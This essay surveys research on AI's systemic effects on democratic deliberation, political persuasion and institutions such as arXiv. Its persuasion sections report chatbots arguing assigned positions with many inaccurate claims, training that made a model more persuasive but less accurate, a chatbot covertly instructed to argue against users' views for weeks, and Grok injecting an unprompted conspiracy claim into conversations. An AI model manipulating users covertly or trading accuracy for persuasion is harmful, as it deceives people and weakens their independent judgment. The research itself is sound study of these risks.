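A well-being benchmark describes one person's conversation with a model, but courts, newspapers, elections and scientific archives depend on what thousands of people do at the same time. Benchmarks do not measure effects at this level, which Weidinger and colleagues call systemic, and ordinary trials usually miss them too.

Suppose researchers want to know how AI writing tools affect an archive of scientific papers. They recruit 10,000 scientists who each send the archive two papers a month, and give half of them an AI model. Those 5,000 now send three papers a month, so the archive gets 25,000 papers a month instead of 20,000, and the volunteers who check them fall a week behind. When the researchers compare the two groups, they find that scientists with the model send one more paper a month. They find no difference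 in waiting time, because every paper waits in the same queue and both groups now wait a week longer.

Such effects can also be slow. A newspaper may take ten years to lose its readers' trust, so a month-long trial would end too early to measure the loss. Researchers can't easily compare countries with and without AI either, because chatbots spread to most of the world within a few years.

When a group is small, researchers can include all of it in an experiment. They have run such experiments on public deliberation, in which people weigh reasons together before deciding on a public question.

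### The Habermas Machine

Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people discuss a public question over several sessions, are expensive and can include only a few people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested whether language models could take over part of the work. Like a mediator, their system takes each person's views in private and then proposes a text that all of them might accept. They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, whose theory holds that people reasoning together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

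About five people each write a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a program counts those predictions as votes.

Suppose there are three drafts: one strongly in favour, one compromise and one strongly against. The model predicts that, of five people, two would rank them in that order, two would rank them in the reverse order, and one would put the compromise first. The compromise is only one person's first choice, but it beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two, so a voting rule that compares drafts in pairs picks it.

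The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system produces new drafts that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank those too. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The experiments had 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 groups to mediate and paid them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time.

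That is a modest advantage over amateurs. The human mediators had no round of criticism, and their statements were shorter, averaging 105 words to the machine's 126. People still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length, but a professional mediator who could also read the criticisms might well do better. In later experiments, people preferred the statement revised after criticism to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time.

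Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on the minority side of a question from the percentage on the majority side. A group split four to one scores 60, and a group split three to two scores 20. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one person switching sides in every five groups. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent in one set of participants.

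In a comparison experiment, people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and disagreement did not change. With mediation, groups converged even when they preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's, so the effect probably comes from having a mediator, whether human or machine. The machine writes a statement in seconds, while a person needs several minutes, and it could in principle serve hundreds of people at once, but the researchers tested only small groups.

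### Is agreement the right target?

The system learned to write statements that people endorse, and endorsement is also the main measure of its success. A vague statement could score well because it gives nobody anything to object to. Outside judges rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, which is some evidence that the system wasn't succeeding through vagueness. But training a later version harder on endorsement might well produce vaguer statements.

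Some critics reject consensus as a target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want discussion organised to produce consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views by talking. Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They suggest that people may endorse a statement because it fairly records the group's remaining disagreements, giving later talks a starting point.

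Palomo Hernández also argues that every way of combining opinions contains a view about what deliberation is for. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules that show this. One picks the statement with the highest total approval, and the other picks the statement with the highest approval from its least satisfied member. If five people rate one draft 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of ten, and rate another 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6, the first rule picks the draft that one person strongly dislikes, and the second picks the draft that everyone finds acceptable. Choosing between the rules is a political decision, much like choosing welfare weights for a benchmark.

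The Habermas Machine also does not inform participants. Separate systems would have to do that, according to a sample report on the machine in *Democratic AI is Possible*, a 2024 framework for assessing AI tools that support collective decisions. Real assemblies usually hear from experts first. If participants are wrong about the facts, the machine may write a statement that balances their views well but repeats their mistakes.

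People may also refuse to take part in deliberation that uses AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which 1,850 Germans judged how useful AI would be for various tasks in a deliberation. They were less willing to join a discussion that AI helped to run, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not seen what such a system produces, so experience might change their minds. But if sceptics stay away, any common ground the system finds will be among people who like AI more than the general public does.

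The 2026 paper by the team behind the machine treats this problem as part of a trilemma described by the political scientist James Fishkin. Ideally, everybody in a democracy would take part, count equally and think carefully, but arrangements that achieve two of these goals tend to lose the third. Elections include everyone equally but don't require much thought, while assemblies are thoughtful and equal but small. An AI mediator might allow larger assemblies.

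*Habermolt* (2026) argues that the remaining limit on deliberation is human attention, since people must still read, write and come back as a discussion develops. Its AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which removes that limit but also the part of deliberation in which people change their minds because they heard a good reason. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should instead support the human and relational side of democratic participation.

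The dispute is partly about what to measure. If the aim is a text that a council can act on, endorsement is a reasonable proxy, and representatives might be enough. Measuring whether citizens come to understand one another would require asking participants to state the other side's best argument before the discussion, after it, and again a month later, and recording who declined to take part.

### Do people end up thinking alike?

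An AI mediator that talks to millions of people could make a population's opinions more similar. The best evidence on this from the Habermas Machine comes from a virtual assembly of 200 people, chosen to be representative of the United Kingdom, in which every group discussed the same nine questions. Opinion across the groups moved in a consistent direction on five of the questions.

| Position | Support before, in percent | Support after | Gap between sides before, in points | Gap after |
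|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60 | 75 | 20 | 50 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39 | 51 | 22 | 2 |
| Encourage national pride | 42 | 57 | 16 | 14 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77 | 85 | 54 | 70 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75 | 80 | 50 | 60 |

The last two columns simplify by counting everyone who did not support a position as opposing it. They show that opinions can move in the same direction without becoming more alike. Opinion became more lopsided on prisons, the minimum wage and net zero, but on asylum an assembly that had leaned one way ended up almost evenly divided. The evidence for the last three shifts was marginal.

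All the groups used the same AI mediator, so a political slant in it could have pushed them all the same way. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements on one side moved further towards that side, and found no clear sign of it. A stronger check would give half the groups a mediator built on a different company's model. If the two halves moved in different directions, the difference between the models would be the likely reason.

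The same idea would work for a whole country. Researchers could ask a panel of people the same questions every year, record which chatbot each person uses, and measure how much the answers vary. It would be a warning sign if opinions grew more similar among users of the same chatbot but drifted apart between users of different ones. They could compare samples of people's writing in the same way. Because people choose their chatbots, the panel would need to start before most of its members had settled on one.

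### How persuasive chatbots are in experiments

A mediator is supposed to be neutral, but a chatbot could also argue for a position. How much its arguments change people's views matters for any institution that depends on people making up their own minds.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. Some of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for an assigned position for about nine minutes, and people rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group did. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to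 GPT-4o remained a month later.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training adding about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A developer would need about 160 times as much computing power to gain that much from size alone.

Among models that companies had trained further with their own methods, size had no reliable effect on persuasiveness. The researchers used a reward model to choose the most persuasive replies from a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the older and much larger GPT-4o. A general capability score, in mathematics or anything else, would therefore be a poor guide to which models can sway voters.

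Personal details about the listener added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Facts worked better than personal details, and a model told to use information and evidence was 27 percent more persuasive than one told only to be persuasive.

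Many of those factual claims were wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Its later training had made it more persuasive than the older version but about 12.5 points less accurate.

When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to invent facts, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. The likelier explanation for the errors of persuasive models is that people respond to the number of claims, and a model that makes 25 claims in a conversation gets more of them wrong than one that makes ten. If a developer trains on persuasion alone, accuracy falls because the target doesn't reward it, as with the unmeasured half of Holmstrom and Milgrom's teaching job.

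Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, found that dialogues with AI affected people's choice between the leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections more than video advertisements typically do. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on this research, points out that the chatbots' facts were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions, a difference that a single accuracy score for a model would hide.

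### From opinions to actions

All these studies measured what people said they thought, which is itself a proxy. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk to a model, then asked them to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. In one experiment, people who had talked to a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had discussed a neutral topic with a model. In a later experiment, the difference was 19.7 points.

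The versions of the chatbot that changed the most opinions were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and method in the earlier experiment, and 0.18 across eight methods in the later one. Arguing with information was among the best methods for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still increased them. Most changes of opinion came from people who had disagreed with the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported it.

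With so few combinations, a moderate link could have gone unnoticed, especially since all eight methods were similarly good at getting signatures. Even so, researchers who want to know whether AI changes people's behavior should measure that behavior. Signing a petition takes a minute, so an effect on signing may not extend to voting.

### What happens outside the experiment

Participants in all of these experiments were paid to talk about politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people are not paid to do this. They had in mind a case from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

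Researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for eight weeks. In the stealth group, the chatbot had instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

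Over eight weeks, the stealth chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers are spread. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated one question as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the stealth chatbot shifted 1 percent of votes, which could easily be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted 21 percent.

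The stealth chatbot failed mostly because it had few opportunities to persuade people. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and by the end 60 percent of the group had had such a conversation. The researchers had chosen basic income because it comes up easily, so a campaign about abortion or a foreign war might do worse.

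The tenfold gap probably overstates the difference in lasting influence. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately after it ended, and the earlier British experiments suggest that more than half of such an effect disappears within a month. The small stealth effect is what remained after weeks of ordinary use.

The total effect on an electorate is the share of people who have a persuasive conversation times the effect on each of them. If one voter in 20 had a conversation like the one at the end of the trial, which shifted opinion by 21 points, opinion would shift by about one point overall, the same as the estimate for eight weeks of stealth persuasion. One point could decide a close election, and a company that pushed all its users in one direction would reach far more people than any campaign. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to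 persuade openly to have much effect, and that regulators and customers would be more likely to notice. That seems right for large shifts, but a trial of 3,160 people is too small to rule out a shift of one or two points.

AI companies could answer part of the question from their own records by measuring how often users' conversations turn to politics and how long those conversations last.

### How AI might weaken institutions

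Persuasion is deliberate, but Hartzog and Silbey (2025), law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI can damage institutions such as the rule of law, universities and the free press without anyone intending it. In their account, these institutions last because they can adapt while people continue to regard their knowledge and decisions as legitimate. This depends on relationships in which people are open with each other, answer for what they do and feel able to challenge the way things are done. In a podcast interview, *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026), they discuss their view that the design of AI systems is fundamentally incompatible with such relationships, even without misuse.

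The paper appeared in December 2025, and Andrew Perlman published a reply within two months. A review of both in Jotwell, a journal in which law professors review one another's work, begins by noting that public trust in institutions has fallen in polls year after year. This decline complicates any test of the theory, because a further two-point drop in 2027 could be due to AI or to whatever was already lowering trust.

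The theory is hard to test because almost any trouble at a court or a university would seem to confirm it. It becomes testable if it predicts something specific, for example that courts whose clerks draft with AI will change their precedents less often, or that junior staff in those courts will question fewer decisions. Researchers can count both. They would also need to count benefits, such as shorter waits for people who can't afford a long case, since an institution can lose something and still serve people better.

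### arXiv's cap on submissions

Figures published by arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them, show the strain. Volunteers check that each submission is a genuine piece of research. arXiv's announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that it received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016.

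Submissions to arXiv grew by about 10 percent a year between 2016 and 2024. At that pace, it would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, over 15,000 fewer than it did. Some of the extra papers will be good research that AI helped people do faster. But Gault (2026) reports that arXiv has also received more thin, narrow papers and more studies split into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small number of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

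From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. It called the limit a stopgap while it works out new rules and improves its checks. arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The rise in submissions does not show that the cap failed. Suppose that in September 1,000 people sent five papers each and 35,000 people sent one, for a total of 40,000. In October the cap cuts the first group's 5,000 papers to 2,000. If 5,000 new people send one paper each, the total still rises to 42,000, even though the cap worked as intended. October also has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1 percent.

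The cap also has drawbacks. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit, and that how much science enters the record each month now depends on the moderators' time. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, notes that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so a large team can take turns. The limit therefore mainly restricts people who work alone or in small groups, including some who are simply productive and not flooding the archive.

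### How to tell whether screening improved

To judge the cap, arXiv would need to know how well its moderators separate good papers from bad ones, and how much time and effort that takes. No single number is enough, because moderators who approved every paper immediately would score very well on speed without screening out any bad papers. The table lists some indicators that would be fairly easy to collect and how each could mislead.

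| Indicator | Sign of better screening | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time for papers that moderators accept | Shorter waits | Moderators may be checking less carefully |
| Support tickets per 100 submissions | Fewer than September's 22 or so | Authors may give up asking for help |
| Readers' complaints per 1,000 posted papers | Fewer | Readers may give up complaining |
| Posted papers with an invented reference | A smaller share | Authors can fix the references and leave the rest |
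| Good papers among those rejected | A smaller share | Experts disagree about what is good |

Invented references are the easiest of these to measure, because a program can look up whether a cited paper exists. The Next Web describes a study that found at least one invented reference in about 1 in 2,828 papers in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. arXiv can now suspend people for a year for such signs of unchecked AI writing. *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'* quotes the metascience researcher Reese Richardson, who doubts that punishments will work at this scale.

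An archive that judged itself by how many of its papers had invented references would have the same problem as a mathematics benchmark, because the easily checked fault would disappear first. Papers with correct references but no substance could remain. CERN Courier reports that readers can also complain about papers that the archive's detection program missed. These complaints cover more kinds of fault but depend on readers taking the trouble to make them.

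The most informative but most expensive indicator would come from experts re-reading a random sample of accepted and rejected papers without knowing the moderators' decisions. Suppose they found that 10 percent of papers accepted before the cap fell below arXiv's standard, compared with 6 percent of those accepted afterwards. With 200 accepted papers from each period, this difference could easily be due to chance, but with 1,000 from each it would be convincing.

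At half an hour per paper, reading 1,000 papers takes 500 hours. Physics Today quotes a former astrophysics moderator who spent about 30 seconds on each paper. If all of arXiv's moderators worked at that speed, checking every paper submitted in September once would have taken about 340 hours. Measuring the quality of the screening would thus take more work than the screening itself, which is a good reason for someone other than the volunteers to fund it.

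arXiv introduced the cap for every subject on the same day, so no part of the archive can serve as a comparison. Starting with half of its subject areas would have provided one, though authors might have moved papers between subjects to avoid the limit. An earlier change is easier to study. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science only, and researchers could still compare that subject with the others before and after.

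### What a research programme would record

Researchers could study other institutions the same way if they start early enough. The most urgent step is to record how an institution works before it adopts AI, because this can't be done later. A court could record how long cases take, how often a higher court overturns its judgments and how many filings cite cases that don't exist. A tax office could record how many callers get a correct answer. Several years of figures are more useful than a single year's because they show existing trends, such as the long decline in trust, that would otherwise look like an effect of AI.

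The next step is to introduce AI in stages. Suppose a justice ministry plans to give clerks in 20 courts an assistant that summarises case files. It draws lots to decide which ten courts get the assistant in January and which ten get it in July. By June the typical case takes 34 weeks in the first ten courts and 38 in the others, down from 40 in both groups. Something else has evidently sped up all the courts by two weeks, so the assistant saved about four. If the second ten courts gain a similar amount after July, the ministry can be more confident in that estimate.

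Such a study needs many courts, for the same reason that the Turkish school trial needed more classrooms. If a study covers N cases, with m in each court, it provides about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

separate cases, where ρ is the share of the variation between cases that comes from which court handled them. With 200 cases in each of the 20 courts and ρ of only 0.05, the 4,000 cases are worth about 365. Adding more courts would help much more than adding more cases from the same ones.

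Staged introduction measures the effects of only the tool that the ministry controls. Lawyers and litigants in all 20 courts will keep using their own chatbots during the rollout. To measure the effects of that use, researchers need data from the chatbot companies, such as how many conversations a month concern a court case and what share of them end with a draft filing. The companies could run an analysis that outside researchers wrote in advance and release only the totals, which would protect users' privacy.

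Without such access, researchers have to build a substitute, as Velez and colleagues did with their own chatbot, which let them change its instructions and measure the effects. But they had to pay people to hold at least ten conversations a week on it, and their results come from 3,160 users, while the large companies have hundreds of millions. Their funding came from a grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, rather than from an AI company with a stake in the results.

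### Who measures what

Funding and access affect which questions researchers answer. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have studied what models can do to people. Google DeepMind's researchers have studied whether a tool the company designed helps, and Anthropic's have studied what the company's users already do. In the stealth experiment, academic researchers examined what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

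| Researchers | What they measured | Whom they studied | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and universities (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Opinions, petition signatures and donations after one conversation | Paid British adults | How often such conversations happen |
| Google DeepMind (Tessler and colleagues) | Endorsement of statements, agreement within groups | British adults in small groups | What anybody decided afterwards |
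| Anthropic | Signs of risk in conversations, kinds of work, users' hopes | Claude users | People who don't use Claude |
| Columbia and Yale (Velez and colleagues) | Opinions during eight weeks of use | Voters in three American states | Other chatbots, and effects on people who did not take part |

Each choice is reasonable, since a government institute wants to know the worst that a model could do and a company can see its own logs. But all four studies look at individuals or small groups, so their results would not show delays at an archive or the quality of a court's judgments. The institutions themselves hold those records. arXiv could publish monthly figures on waiting times, complaints and appeals by subject, as it already does for submissions, and outside researchers could then work out whether the cap had helped.
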